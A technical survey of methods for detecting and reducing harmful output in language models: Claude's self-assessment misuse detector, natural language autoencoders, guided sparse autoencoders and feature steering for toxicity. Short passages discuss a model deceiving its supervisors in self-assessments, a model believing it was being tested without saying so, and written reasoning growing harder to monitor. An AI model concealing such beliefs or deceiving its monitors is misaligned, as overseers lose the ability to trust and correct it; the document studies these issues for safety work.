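Anthropic's newest detector uses Claude's own assessments instead of its activations. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking it to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should look at it, and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation. The user does not see this exchange.

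Like a probe, the method needs little extra computation because it reuses work the model has already done. The intermediate results from processing the conversation are still in memory, so the model needs to process only the new instruction. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system, the coded part of the answer takes about ten tokens and the procedure adds less than 2% to the computation. A separate safety model that rereads every conversation can use nearly a quarter of a system's computing power.

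On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while raising false alarms on 1% of the rest. The stronger classifier is a prompted language model, so these figures measure agreement with another model and don't account for harm that both miss.

Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, most alarms can be false if harmful conversations are rare. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is harmful. Among 100,000 conversations, the system would catch 78 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag 999 of the others, so about 93% of its alarms would be false. To handle this, Anthropic does not act on single alarms. According to 凤凰网, the system groups each day's flags by organization and sends accounts with several serious ones to the safety team. In one investigation, the system found that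 a single customer had committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, and Anthropic passed the evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

The same assessment performed poorly when used to block requests in real time, lowering attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. An attacker who gets blocked learns at once which wording failed and can try another, whereas a silent flag provides no such feedback. Nearly all the comparisons between features and raw activations measure a detector's accuracy on a fixed set of prompts, which does not establish how well it works against someone who adapts to it.

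Self-assessment has an advantage over a probe when the kind of harm is new, because a probe learns the categories in its training labels. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud from the training data for self-assessment, Claude still caught nearly as many cases of the missing kind as before, including over 80% of fraud cases. Larger models also did better in a separate test of four model sizes, where the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both at a 1% false alarm rate.

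This approach requires training. A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full safety rules and wrote example assessments. Claude learned to imitate these through supervised fine-tuning, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct format, categories and priorities. The fine-tuning loss covered only the assessments, so that Claude would not learn to imitate the harmful conversations. Claude is likely to miss anything that Mythos Preview fails to recognize. Of the approaches compared earlier, this one combines prompting and supervised fine-tuning, and it does not disentangle the model's representations.

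The method also relies on the model's honesty, because a model that deceives its user in an answer can deceive its supervisors in the assessment that follows. Self-assessment is therefore better suited to catching misuse by people than misbehaviour by the model. Anthropic has returned to examining the model's internals to detect misbehaviour.

### Translating activations into text

Like an SAE, a natural language autoencoder is trained to reconstruct a model's activations, but it encodes each activation as text instead of a list of mostly zeros. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) starts with two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation x and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces an activation x̂.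 Reinforcement learning trains the two together to make x̂ close to x.

Nothing in this training rewards descriptions for being true or readable, so two copies of a model could in principle use a code that people can't read. The researchers found that in three Claude models, the descriptions nonetheless read as plausible accounts and became more informative as training went on. For example, they could reveal a user's occupation that the model had inferred from context. During the safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions pointed to cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers corroborated these findings with independent methods. AI agents given the tool also outperformed the baselines at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

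The text descriptions from a natural language autoencoder separate concepts loosely, since they can mention an insult and a hospital in different words. But they provide no fixed list of features, no number to compare with a threshold and no single direction to remove. Writing a description also requires running a whole language model, while a probe needs one multiplication per coordinate. A probe can therefore check every token for one known danger, but a natural language autoencoder is more useful when an investigator does not know what to look for.

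Anthropic's researchers also have a readout that takes less compute, the Jacobian lens. It calculates how small changes in an activation affect the model's later computation and uses the average effect to name the concepts present. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations and discarding the groups that gave noisy results. The new version reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. It still uses a single linear map for each layer and no sparse dictionary.

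In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, 2026, Lindsey explains that the interpretability team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team changed direction partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. As written reasoning becomes less informative, monitors that read activations become more important. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, though Lindsey does not yet consider these tools reliable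 enough to be a primary line of defence.

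## Training a dictionary to keep toxicity in one feature

Google DeepMind's team looked for harmful intent in an SAE and found no single feature that could fit even the training examples. An engineer who wants a toxicity feature may have the same trouble. Searching a trained dictionary helps only if it contains the feature, so some researchers use labels during training to create one.

### Why reconstruction alone does not produce the feature

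SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction from few active features, regardless of which concepts people care about. Suppose a model represents insults along a direction d₁ and threats along a perpendicular direction d₂, both of length 1, and texts rarely contain both. A single toxicity feature would have to point halfway between them, along t = (d₁ + d₂)/√2. Its best reconstruction of a pure insult d₁ is t/√2, which leaves a squared error of 1/2. Two separate features can reconstruct a pure insult or a pure threat perfectly with only one feature active. Training therefore favours the narrow features over the broad one whenever the dictionary has room for them. Larger dictionaries often divide a concept further, a tendency known as feature splitting.

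Features can also be too broad. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider et al., 2025) compared the 80 most active units for each of four parts of speech. The four sets overlapped by about 38% in the raw activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and still by about 18% in an SAE with 16,000 features.

In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found an even clearer failure in GPT-2. They asked the model about six kinds of biographical fact, such as a person's university, and measured how much more the best SAE feature revealed about the kind of fact than the second-best did. The difference was 0.000 for all six.

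### Reserving a unit for toxicity

In *SCAR* (Sparse Conditioned Autoencoder), Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) reserved the first unit of an SAE for a concept they had labels for. They attached the SAE to the MLP output in layer 25 of the base version of Llama 3 8B. The SAE expands 4,096 numbers to 24,576 and keeps the 2,048 largest, so it is far less sparse than the Qwen Team's SAEs.

The training loss has two parts with equal weight:

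L = ‖x̂ − x‖²/‖x‖² + CE(s, y), where s = sigmoid(h₀),

CE(s, y) = −y log s − (1 − y) log(1 − s).

The first part is the usual reconstruction loss. The second is the cross-entropy, where h₀ is the encoder's raw output for the reserved unit and y is the label. For toxicity, y is the Perspective score of a text from RealToxicityPrompts. If a text has the label 1, the cross-entropy is 0.11 when s = 0.9 and 2.30 when s = 0.1, so training pushes the unit up on toxic texts and down on harmless ones.

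The labels describe whole texts, but the SAE processes one token at a time. Härle and colleagues gave every token the label of its text, so the word "the" in a toxic sentence counts as toxic. They expected such errors to average out. If an activation occurs in texts whose average label is q, the expected cross-entropy loss is lowest at s = q, so a word that is equally common in toxic and harmless texts ends up near 0.5 in a balanced training set, while a slur that appears almost only in toxic texts ends up near 1. Because attention also brings information from earlier words into each activation, the unit's value can be high on a harmless word in the middle of a tirade.

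An engineer can detect toxicity by reading the value of h₀. The researchers sorted texts into five bands by their Perspective scores, and the average value of h₀ rose from band to band, even on ToxicChat, a collection of user messages to chatbots that they had not used in training. The best feature of an ordinary SAE hardly changed between the bands. The researchers also trained decision trees to classify texts from the features, and the trees for SCAR needed up to 98% fewer nodes to reach the same accuracy.

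All these comparisons were with an ordinary SAE, which was trained without labels. None were with a linear probe, although the reserved unit is almost exactly a linear probe, since one row of the encoder supplies its weights and cross-entropy is the standard loss for training a probe. The only difference is that the reconstruction loss also acts on those weights. This might make the unit more robust on unfamiliar texts or slightly worse at detecting toxicity, and the experiments give no evidence either way.

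Unlike a probe, SCAR's reserved unit has a decoder direction, which makes steering possible. SCAR multiplies the unit's activation h₀ by a factor α, leaves the other features unchanged, decodes the result, and replaces the MLP's output with it. At α = −100, toxicity fell by about 15% on average and by up to 30% for highly toxic prompts, with little change on standard benchmarks. For harmless text, h₀ is below zero, so a negative α makes the product positive and adds the toxicity direction. This may be one reason the reductions were largest on toxic prompts, though those prompts also had the most toxicity to remove.

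Steering with an ordinary SAE lowered toxicity scores at every setting, including those meant to raise them, because the model started repeating single characters, which Perspective rates as non-toxic. Perspective scores can also be wrong for SCAR's fluent outputs. In one published example, the prompt makes an obscene accusation against a rabbi. The unsteered continuation scored 0.90, while the steered one changed the accusation to child abuse, insisted that it was no hoax, and scored 0.10.

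### From one reserved unit to many

In 2025 Härle and colleagues presented a successor, the guided sparse autoencoder (G-SAE), at NeurIPS. It reads the residual stream instead of the MLP output, after layer 11 for toxicity, and can reserve many units at once. One version reserves 24 for personal data such as names and telephone numbers, which the training set marks word by word. Every feature now lies between 0 (the concept is absent) and 1 (it is fully present). The cross-entropy is averaged over the reserved units. Concept bottleneck models also train units on labels, but they make the language model's own predictions pass through those units.

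G-SAE also steers differently. The SAE no longer replaces anything inside the model. Its decoder columns serve as steering vectors:

x′ = x + α Σ βᵢγᵢDᵢ, with βᵢ = ‖x‖/‖Dᵢ‖.

Here Dᵢ is the column for concept i. The factor βᵢ scales it to the length of the current activation, so α is a fraction of that length. The researchers set α to −0.4 for toxicity. The factor γᵢ is 1 when steering only one concept. With several concepts, γᵢ equals the feature's strength fᵢ to suppress the concept and 1 − fᵢ to strengthen it.

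With several concepts, G-SAE does not steer a text away from insults if the text's insult feature is 0. With a single concept, it uses the dictionary only to choose a direction and steers harmless text as strongly as toxic text, so it would damage the medical text from the earlier example.

### The Feature Monosemanticity Score

To check whether guidance had isolated the concepts, Härle and colleagues defined the Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS), which has three parts. It uses a decision tree to classify equal numbers of texts with and without a concept, based on the SAE's features.

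The capacity, A₀, is the accuracy of the best single feature. Local disentanglement is the accuracy lost when that feature is removed and the next-best one takes its place:

local = 2(A₀ − A₁).

Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, so the factor of 2 puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. Global disentanglement depends on the accuracy gained by letting the tree use more features. If Cᵢ is the accuracy after i steps of growth and n the number of steps until the tree is nearly perfect, then

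global = 1 − [(C₁ − A₀) + … + (Cₙ − A₀)]/n.

The score combines the three:

FMS = A₀ × (local + global)/2.

A perfect feature scores 1 × (1 + 1)/2 = 1 because it classifies every text correctly, removing it reduces accuracy to chance, and adding other features does not improve accuracy. For toxicity, the ordinary SAE scores 0.69 × (0.00 + 0.74)/2 = 0.26 and G-SAE scores 0.78 × (0.14 + 0.80)/2 = 0.37.

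| Concept and SAE | Best single feature | Local | Global | FMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, ordinary | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Toxicity, guided | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Shakespearean style, ordinary | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Shakespearean style, guided | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Personal data, ordinary | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| Personal data, guided | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.62 |

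For all 26 concepts, guidance succeeded in making the reserved feature the most informative one. On average, the ordinary SAE needed 41 features to match the accuracy of one guided feature, and for usernames, telephone numbers and IP addresses it needed more than 750.

The combined score is harder to interpret than its parts, because low values can mean opposite things. If a dictionary's features have nothing to do with toxicity, the best feature classifies at chance (A₀ = 0.5), removing it does not lower accuracy (local = 0), and adding other features does not raise it (global = 1). The score is then 0.5 × (0 + 1)/2 = 0.25.

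Another dictionary might have four flawless features, for insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on identity, each of which finds a different quarter of the toxic texts and raises no false alarms. The best one alone then gives A₀ = 0.625. Removing that feature does not lower the accuracy, because the next is just as good. Adding the others raises the accuracy to 0.75, 0.875 and 1, which gives a global part of 0.81. The score is again 0.625 × (0 + 0.81)/2 = 0.25.

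FMS measures whether a dictionary has one unit for a concept a person has chosen, so a dictionary of perfectly monosemantic features can still score low. The ordinary SAE's 0.26 therefore does not show that its features mix concepts. Härle and colleagues also tried combining the local and global parts of the score with a harmonic mean, which is near zero whenever either part is. This removes the floor of 0.25, and toxicity then scores 0.01 in the ordinary SAE and 0.19 in G-SAE. They kept the simple average because the harmonic mean is too sensitive to small fluctuations.

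The local part also shows that guidance concentrates toxicity in one feature less than the name suggests. A drop of 0.14 on the doubled scale means that removing the guided feature lowers accuracy only from 0.78 to 0.71, so the next-best feature in G-SAE is about as good as the best one in the ordinary SAE. The cross-entropy term trains the reserved unit to carry the concept, but nothing penalizes other units for carrying it too.

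Yang and colleagues added such a penalty to their own label-trained dictionary, AlignSAE. After ordinary SAE training, they train further with a cross-entropy loss on reserved units, a penalty on any correlation between reserved and free units, and a term that makes the reserved units predict the answer to the question. They tested the units by swapping one for another, for example to make GPT-2 answer a question about one kind of fact as if it were about another, and succeeded in 94.8% of cases. They did not test toxicity, and their cross-entropy loss requires that exactly one concept apply to each text, which suits questions about a birth date or an employer, but many texts are both insulting and obscene.

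The ordinary SAE in the FMS table was also a weak baseline, because the researchers had trained it only on the small labelled datasets. In an appendix, they scored an SAE that the research group EleutherAI had trained without labels on 8.5 billion tokens. It scored 0.42 for toxicity, compared with 0.37 for the guided SAE. Training the EleutherAI SAE with guidance on a few million more tokens raised its score to between 0.49 and 0.50. For toxicity, a large, well-trained dictionary apparently helps more than adding guidance to a small one, and guidance then improves the large one a little further. For personal data, the same treatment raised the score from 0.24 to 0.33 but made the SAE noticeably worse at reproducing the model's behaviour.

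### How much guidance adds to steering

Härle and colleagues then had Llama 3 8B continue texts using each of six methods. For toxicity, the success rate is the average of a language-quality grade from a larger Llama model and 1 minus the Perspective score.

| Method | Toxicity | Shakespearean style | Both at once | Personal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
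| PreADD | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Model Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary SAE | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| In-context vectors | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Difference vector | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| G-SAE | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

G-SAE comes first or ties for first everywhere, but on toxicity it beats a plain difference vector by only 0.01. The unsteered model already has a success rate of 0.89, which leaves little room for improvement. Because the language grade cannot exceed 1, that rate means the model's average Perspective score was at most 0.22. The limit is 0.06 for the difference vector and 0.04 for G-SAE. G-SAE's advantage was clearer when a judge model compared the continuations in pairs.

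A short calculation suggests why the two directions perform alike. Let r be the part of an activation that the other features leave unexplained, and suppose that the toxicity unit is 1 on toxic text and 0 elsewhere. The decoder column that minimizes the squared reconstruction error is then

D₀ = average of r over toxic text − average of r over harmless text.

This is a difference vector that leaves out whatever the rest of the dictionary already accounts for. The plain difference vector used 120 samples and no training loop, while G-SAE went through its dataset 100 times. The extra work helped on personal data, where G-SAE scored 0.53 and the plain difference vector scored 0.42. That task had 24 precise labels and required changing several concepts at once.

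The researchers credit G-SAE's results on toxicity to the factor γ, which adapts the steering strength to how toxic the text is. But their rule fixes γ at 1 for a single concept, so it cannot explain those results. Adapting the strength may still be a good idea. Fereidouni and colleagues erased concepts from a model through either its raw activations or SAE features, and found that SAE features helped mainly when they were also used to decide how much to change. When the relevant units were set to zero, SAE features gave the better result in only 19 of 40 comparisons. That rose to 38 of 40 when each unit was reduced in proportion to the probability that its current value came from the target concept. If that probability is 25%, for instance, the unit keeps 75% of its value.

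The ordinary SAE's 0.95 is also remarkable, because a year earlier, steering with an ordinary SAE had made the model output repeated characters. The new result used a different steering rule, which adds a vector of controlled length and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Some of the progress from SCAR to G-SAE therefore comes from this rule rather than from the labels.

A low toxicity score does not measure whether the text remains faithful. In one printed example, a news sentence breaks off after reporting that one man called another "stupid". The plain model continues with an insult, while G-SAE continues with "visitor" and a remark on how important the visitor's role is. G-SAE's continuation is non-toxic and fluent, but it misreports the quarrel.

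The table leaves out supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a plain instruction to be polite. The closest method to prompting is PreADD, which runs the model a second time with a description of toxic talk in front of the text, then moves the predictions away from those of the second run. In a separate test, G-SAE lowered the toxicity of the post-trained Llama 3 8B by 87%, so steering can still help after fine-tuning, but the test did not compare the two from the same starting point. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, G-SAE lowered toxicity by 86%, but grammar and spelling worsened by 12%, compared with about 1% on the smaller models.

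Guidance also needs labels before training, and adding a new concept requires retraining. For toxicity, both the training labels and the evaluation scores come from Perspective, so a unit scores better when it reproduces Perspective's mistakes, such as the false positives that Hartmann and colleagues list. Once Perspective API has shut down, guiding an SAE with new texts will require another source of labels.

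### Toxicity as several concepts

Guidance raised the score for personal data by 0.34 but for toxicity by only 0.11. Härle and colleagues suspect that toxicity is too complex for one feature and propose splitting it, for instance into hate speech and profanity. Their own SAE provides slight evidence for this, since the guided feature responds throughout toxic sentences while the second-best feature responds only to swear words.

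An annotation guide in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) treats toxicity as a broad label and sets separate tests for obscenity, threats, insults and identity attacks. Profanity is enough for obscenity. A threat requires an intention or warning of harm, so saying that someone deserves to suffer does not count. An identity attack requires hostility towards a protected group, and mentioning the group is not enough. A hostile remark about a politician can be toxic and insulting without meeting any of the other tests.

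*Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) finds several toxic directions inside GPT-2. Only some of those from different layers are nearly parallel. One from an early layer favours mostly sexual words, while two from the middle layers favour mostly general swearing.

Removing a single direction may not remove a model's information about harmfulness, which is different from toxic wording. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 probes on Llama 3.1 8B, one for each kind of harm, such as employment scams or racial hatred. The probes seemed to share one concept of harm, because in all but one layer a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation in their weights. But when the researchers removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on the rest, the new probes were still accurate.

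The experiment's design alone could have produced the shared direction. Each probe learned to distinguish ten harmful prompts from ten harmless ones, and the harmless prompts all came from the same collection of instructions. Anything peculiar to that collection would shift all 55 probes in the same direction. Their average accuracy fell from 0.90 on held-out prompts to 0.65 on unfamiliar datasets, and the words that triggered them most included "say" and "top". The experiment therefore does not settle whether harm is one concept. The second set of probes does, however, show that removing one direction leaves much of the information in place.

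Another possible explanation for toxicity's low FMS is that its guided feature is less accurate, at 0.78 against about 0.9 for Shakespearean style and personal data. Toxicity is no more spread out over the other features than the other two concepts are. After the guided feature is removed, the next-best one reaches an accuracy of about 0.71 for toxicity and 0.72 for each of the others.

Complexity could cause that, but so could the way the texts were labeled. The labels for personal data mark the exact words, while every token of a toxic text gets the same label. Härle and colleagues also split the continuous Perspective score at 0.5, which puts texts with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 in opposite classes. Training G-SAE with separate labels for insults, threats and obscenity would help decide between the two explanations. The method can handle 24 labels at a time, but they did not report this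 experiment.

### Measures that need no labels

FMS starts with a concept and searches for its feature. Other measures start with a feature and test whether the inputs that activate it have something in common, so they don't need a list of concepts.

The version of the score that *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced for images uses a second network to measure how similar two images are. A feature's score is the average similarity over all pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both activate the feature. The score depends heavily on the second network. If it rates all images as fairly similar, every feature looks coherent. Sparsity also raises the score, regardless of what the dictionary has learned. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied the score to models that encode places on Earth. Fully trained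 SAEs scored higher than a feature that fires equally everywhere, but SAEs whose decoder directions were frozen during training achieved 83% to 87% of that gain.

In July 2026, Filus and Pokuciński proposed the Tversky Monosemanticity Score in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*. It needs neither labels nor a second network. The score describes each input by the set of features that are active on it, meaning above their average strength. A feature's score is the average overlap between pairs of inputs that activate it, where overlap is the number of features the two inputs share divided by the number active in either. Suppose a "wing" feature fires on two birds, one with the set {wing, beak, feathers, sky} and the other with {wing, beak, feathers, branch}. They share three of five features, so their overlap is 0.6. If the feature also fires on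 an aeroplane with {wing, engine, runway, sky}, the aeroplane and the first bird share only two of six, and this overlap of 0.33 lowers the average.

Filus and Pokuciński tested the score on 18 SAEs for each of three image models. In each SAE, they deleted the feature most relevant to a class of images. The higher an SAE's average score, the more accurately this deletion removed the class, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.84. For CLIP, the correlation fell to 0.16 when they deleted 32 features. They did not test a language model.

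The score would probably undervalue a good toxicity feature, because insults appear in texts about football, elections and cooking, and these texts share few other features. A feature that fires only on copies of one abusive chain letter would score much higher, because the copies share nearly everything. FMS has the opposite bias, since it favours a broad feature that matches the label. Either score could mislead an engineer who used it alone to choose a dictionary for a toxicity filter.

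*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured the coherence of features in language models by testing descriptions of them. One language model describes a feature from examples, and another uses the description to rank three new texts by how strongly they activate the feature. Random guessing would give the right order one time in six. Across more than 600 SAEs, the order was right 64.1% of the time for ordinary features and 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features that contribute most to the activations. The gap is small, but it affects the features that matter most for steering.

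Zhang and Wang also found features that fire in different contexts while adding nearly the same direction to the model. If toxicity were split this way, each feature could look coherent and have a clear description, but switching one off would stop toxic output in only some contexts.

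## Detoxifying GPT-2 and Gemma by steering features

Goyal and colleagues compared SAE steering with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and plain instructions, a comparison missing from the SCAR and G-SAE experiments. They used public SAEs for two small base models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, rather than training their own. They searched these SAEs for toxic features and used the ones they found for steering.

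### Finding toxic features by hand

The researchers wrote a sequence of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms and ran it through each model and its SAE. They made two shortlists, one of the five features with the strongest activations and one of the ten features active on the most tokens. They read the automatic descriptions of these features on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, and discarded the irrelevant ones. This left three to eight features per shortlist at each layer. They did this at layers 5 and 10 of GPT-2, which has 12 layers, and at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma, which has 26.

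A list of swearwords has no harmless counterpart, so a feature for slang can also reach the shortlist, and only the manual check removes it. In a workshop poster, Goyal and colleagues instead use ParaDetox, a collection of toxic sentences paired with polite rewrites by people, and pick the features whose activations differ most between the two versions. Both versions have the same topic, so features for the topic largely cancel out.

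Both searches judge a feature by the text that activates it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) point out in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that this does not fully describe what the feature does to the model's output. For example, in Goyal's results for layer 10 of Gemma at the highest steering strength, a feature from the frequency shortlist reduced average toxicity to about 0.11, while the best feature from the other shortlist left it at 0.32, although both had passed the manual check.

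For constant steering, the researchers tried the features one at a time and reported the one that detoxified best, apparently on the same prompts they used for the final scores. That makes the scores somewhat too favourable. They tuned the competing methods less, running DPO and LM-Steer with default settings and ProFS with the best of three layer ranges.

### Ablation and three steering rules

Let x_t be the activation at token t, h_f(x_t) the strength of a toxic feature f there, and v_f its decoder column. Ablation sets the strength to zero, so the SAE's reconstruction loses exactly what the feature contributed:

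x̂′_t = x̂_t − h_f(x_t) v_f.

Steering subtracts a fixed amount instead,

α_f = s × (the feature's maximum activation over the SAE's training data),

with a strength s between 0.5 and 2.5. The three rules differ only in when they subtract it. Constant steering does so at every token of every text, as G-SAE does for a single concept:

x′_t = x_t − α_f v_f.

Steering per input makes the same change at every token, but only if at least one token u in the text activates the feature above a threshold:

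x′_t = x_t − α_f v_f if w_f·x_u > θ_f for some u, and x′_t = x_t otherwise.

Here w_f is the feature's row in the encoder. If several toxic features pass the test, the rule uses the most active one. Steering per token checks each token separately and subtracts every toxic feature that passes there:

x′_t = x_t − Σ α_f v_f, over all f with w_f·x_t > θ_f.

The printed test omits the encoder's offset b. A feature with an offset of −1 stays inactive until w_f·x exceeds 1, but with a threshold of 0.1 the rule would already steer when w_f·x is 0.2. If the code follows the formula, the two conditional rules sometimes steer where the toxic feature is inactive.

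Steering changes the activation much more than ablation does. Suppose a feature's maximum is 10, its strength at the current token is 4, and s is 1.5. Ablation removes 4 units along v_f, while steering removes 1.5 × 10 = 15, which leaves the activation 11 units below zero. Feature strengths in an SAE never go below zero, so ordinary text rarely exposes the model to such activations. The researchers chose the maximum because a typical value would have been useless. The two features they plotted were inactive more than 99.5% of the time, so their averages were close to zero.

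### Toxicity scores for steering and its rivals

The test used the 1,199 hard prompts and the Detoxify scores described earlier, with continuations of up to 20 tokens. For SFT and DPO, the researchers used pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations that an earlier team generated with PPLM. They fine-tuned GPT-2 for three passes over the data and Gemma for one pass with LoRA. LM-Steer learns a linear change to the model's output word vectors. The prompting baseline began each prompt with an instruction to generate only non-toxic content. This is a weak form of prompting because neither base model was trained to follow instructions.

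Ablation lowered average toxicity by about 0.14 on GPT-2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 on Gemma. DPO lowered it more on both models, and so did LM-Steer on Gemma. The researchers name no other baseline that beat ablation in this comparison, so SFT apparently lowered GPT-2's toxicity by no more than about 0.14, even though it used the same training pairs as DPO.

On Gemma, constant steering beat every baseline at strengths of 1.5 and above. DPO and LM-Steer must have had toxicity scores between 0.12 and 0.32 on this model, because both did worse than a layer-20 feature that reduced toxicity to 0.12 and better than the layer-10 feature that reduced it only to 0.32. On GPT-2, constant steering at layer 5 brought toxicity close to zero at strengths 2.0 and 2.5. Goyal and colleagues report an advantage of up to 20% over the baselines in their abstract.

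The GPT-2 result looks much worse when coherence is considered. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded 250 continuations per setting as incoherent, partly coherent or coherent. From strength 1.5 upwards, constant steering made nearly all of GPT-2's text incoherent. Detoxify gives gibberish a low toxicity score, which explains the near-zero toxicity. A better measure would be the share of all prompts whose continuations are both coherent and non-toxic.

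Gemma stayed about as fluent as before at nearly every setting, so its 0.11 is a real improvement on these prompts. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the larger model may tolerate steering better, or that its SAE may be better suited to it, but they did not test these explanations separately. The difference could also come from how steering strength is measured. Strength is expressed as a multiple of a feature's maximum, so 1.5 may be large relative to one model's activations and small relative to the other's. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, a write-up of steering experiments on another model, reports that steering works best at about half the size of a layer's typical activation, and that the workable range around this value is narrow.

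The conditional rules kept GPT-2's text more coherent than constant steering did. Steering per input lowered toxicity more than steering per token, by 0.05 to 0.12, and at layer 10 DPO beat the per-token rule. Per-token steering may work less well because it starts too late. The search picked features that fire on swearwords, but a model predicts a swearword while processing the token before it, when such a feature may still be inactive. On Gemma, however, steering per token at layer 20 was the best conditional method, so timing can't fully explain the difference.

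Every prompt in the test provokes toxicity, so the test could not measure the main benefit of conditional steering, which is that it leaves harmless texts unchanged. The researchers also checked general ability on seven standard benchmarks, using ablation and constant steering at strength 2.5. Accuracy hardly changed, with the largest drops being about 6% for GPT-2, on yes-or-no reading questions, and about 2% for Gemma. They conclude that steering preserves the model's knowledge and only makes it harder for the model to find replacement words.

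GPT-2 writes almost nothing coherent at steering strength 2.5, yet its benchmark scores barely change, so those scores are poor evidence that steering is harmless. Most of these benchmarks compare the probabilities of ready-made answers. If steering makes every answer less likely by the same factor, the ranking and the accuracy stay the same. GPT-2 Small also scores close to chance on several of these tasks, so it has little accuracy to lose.

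The test covers only 20 tokens, or about 15 words. In a longer answer, each steered word becomes part of the model's input, so small disturbances can build up over hundreds of tokens, and this test would miss that build-up. The prompts and the search for features also cover only English profanity and insults. Results were similar for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, which scored 0.31 without steering and up to 0.19 lower when steered with the base model's SAE.

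### A larger dictionary that steers worse

The Gemma SAEs came in two sizes, with about 16,000 and 65,000 features. Steering with the best single feature from the larger SAE left toxicity 0.062 higher than steering with the best one from the smaller SAE, averaged over both layers and all strengths. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to feature splitting, which leaves each feature covering less of toxicity.

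The earlier example with insults and threats shows the effect. If a small dictionary has one feature t = (d₁ + d₂)/√2 for both, subtracting t lowers the readings for insults and for threats. If a large dictionary has d₁ and d₂ separately, subtracting d₁ does nothing about threats. The researchers therefore added the toxic columns of the large dictionary together again:

x′ = x − ᾱ(v₁ + v₂ + … + v_n),

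where ᾱ is the average of the α_f. This cut the gap from 0.062 to 0.01 without harming fluency.

The repair supports the explanation, but the sum also steers more strongly than a single column. The sum of n perpendicular columns of length 1 has length √n, so with three to eight features the steering vector is 1.7 to 2.8 times as long at the same nominal strength. If the columns are nearly parallel, it is almost n times as long. Some of the improvement may come from this extra length. Rescaling the sum to the length of one column would have separated the two effects. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, steering with several features for the same landmark was only marginally better than steering with one well-chosen feature. The gap of 0.062 is also small compared with the difference of 0.21 between two hand-checked features at layer 10, so luck in finding a good feature matters more here than the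 size of the dictionary.

Splitting can help a safety engineer, because a model with separate features for slurs and sexual words would be able to avoid slurs without losing the sexual words. But the engineer has to find all the toxicity features, and missing one leaves that kind of toxicity untouched.

### What DPO and fine-tuning change inside the model

The evidence for Goyal and colleagues' objection that weight training often produces only a shortcut comes from studies of single neurons. Each neuron i in an MLP layer has an input vector k_i, which determines how strongly it fires, and an output vector u_i, which it adds to the residual stream:

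m = Σ a_i u_i, with a_i = σ(k_i·x).

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, identified output vectors in GPT-2 that promote toxic words and found that DPO barely changed them. Every parameter, including the toxic vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its value before training. Activating the corresponding neurons directly can still make the model produce toxic text.

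On their account, many tiny changes in earlier layers add up and shift the activation x, so that k_i·x falls and the toxic neurons fire less. Suppose a toxic neuron fires whenever k_i·x is positive. If the shift lowers k_i·x from 0.5 to −0.1, the neuron stops firing although its weights have not changed, so DPO has bypassed the toxic vector without removing it.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues, in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested whether DPO works only by quieting toxic neurons. In four models, including GPT-2 Medium and Gemma 2 2B, they set the toxic neurons' activations in the original model to their values after DPO. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, depending on the model, so quieter toxic neurons are not the whole mechanism. The toxic neurons made up less than 0.05% of all MLP neurons, which for GPT-2 Medium means fewer than 50 out of about 98,000.

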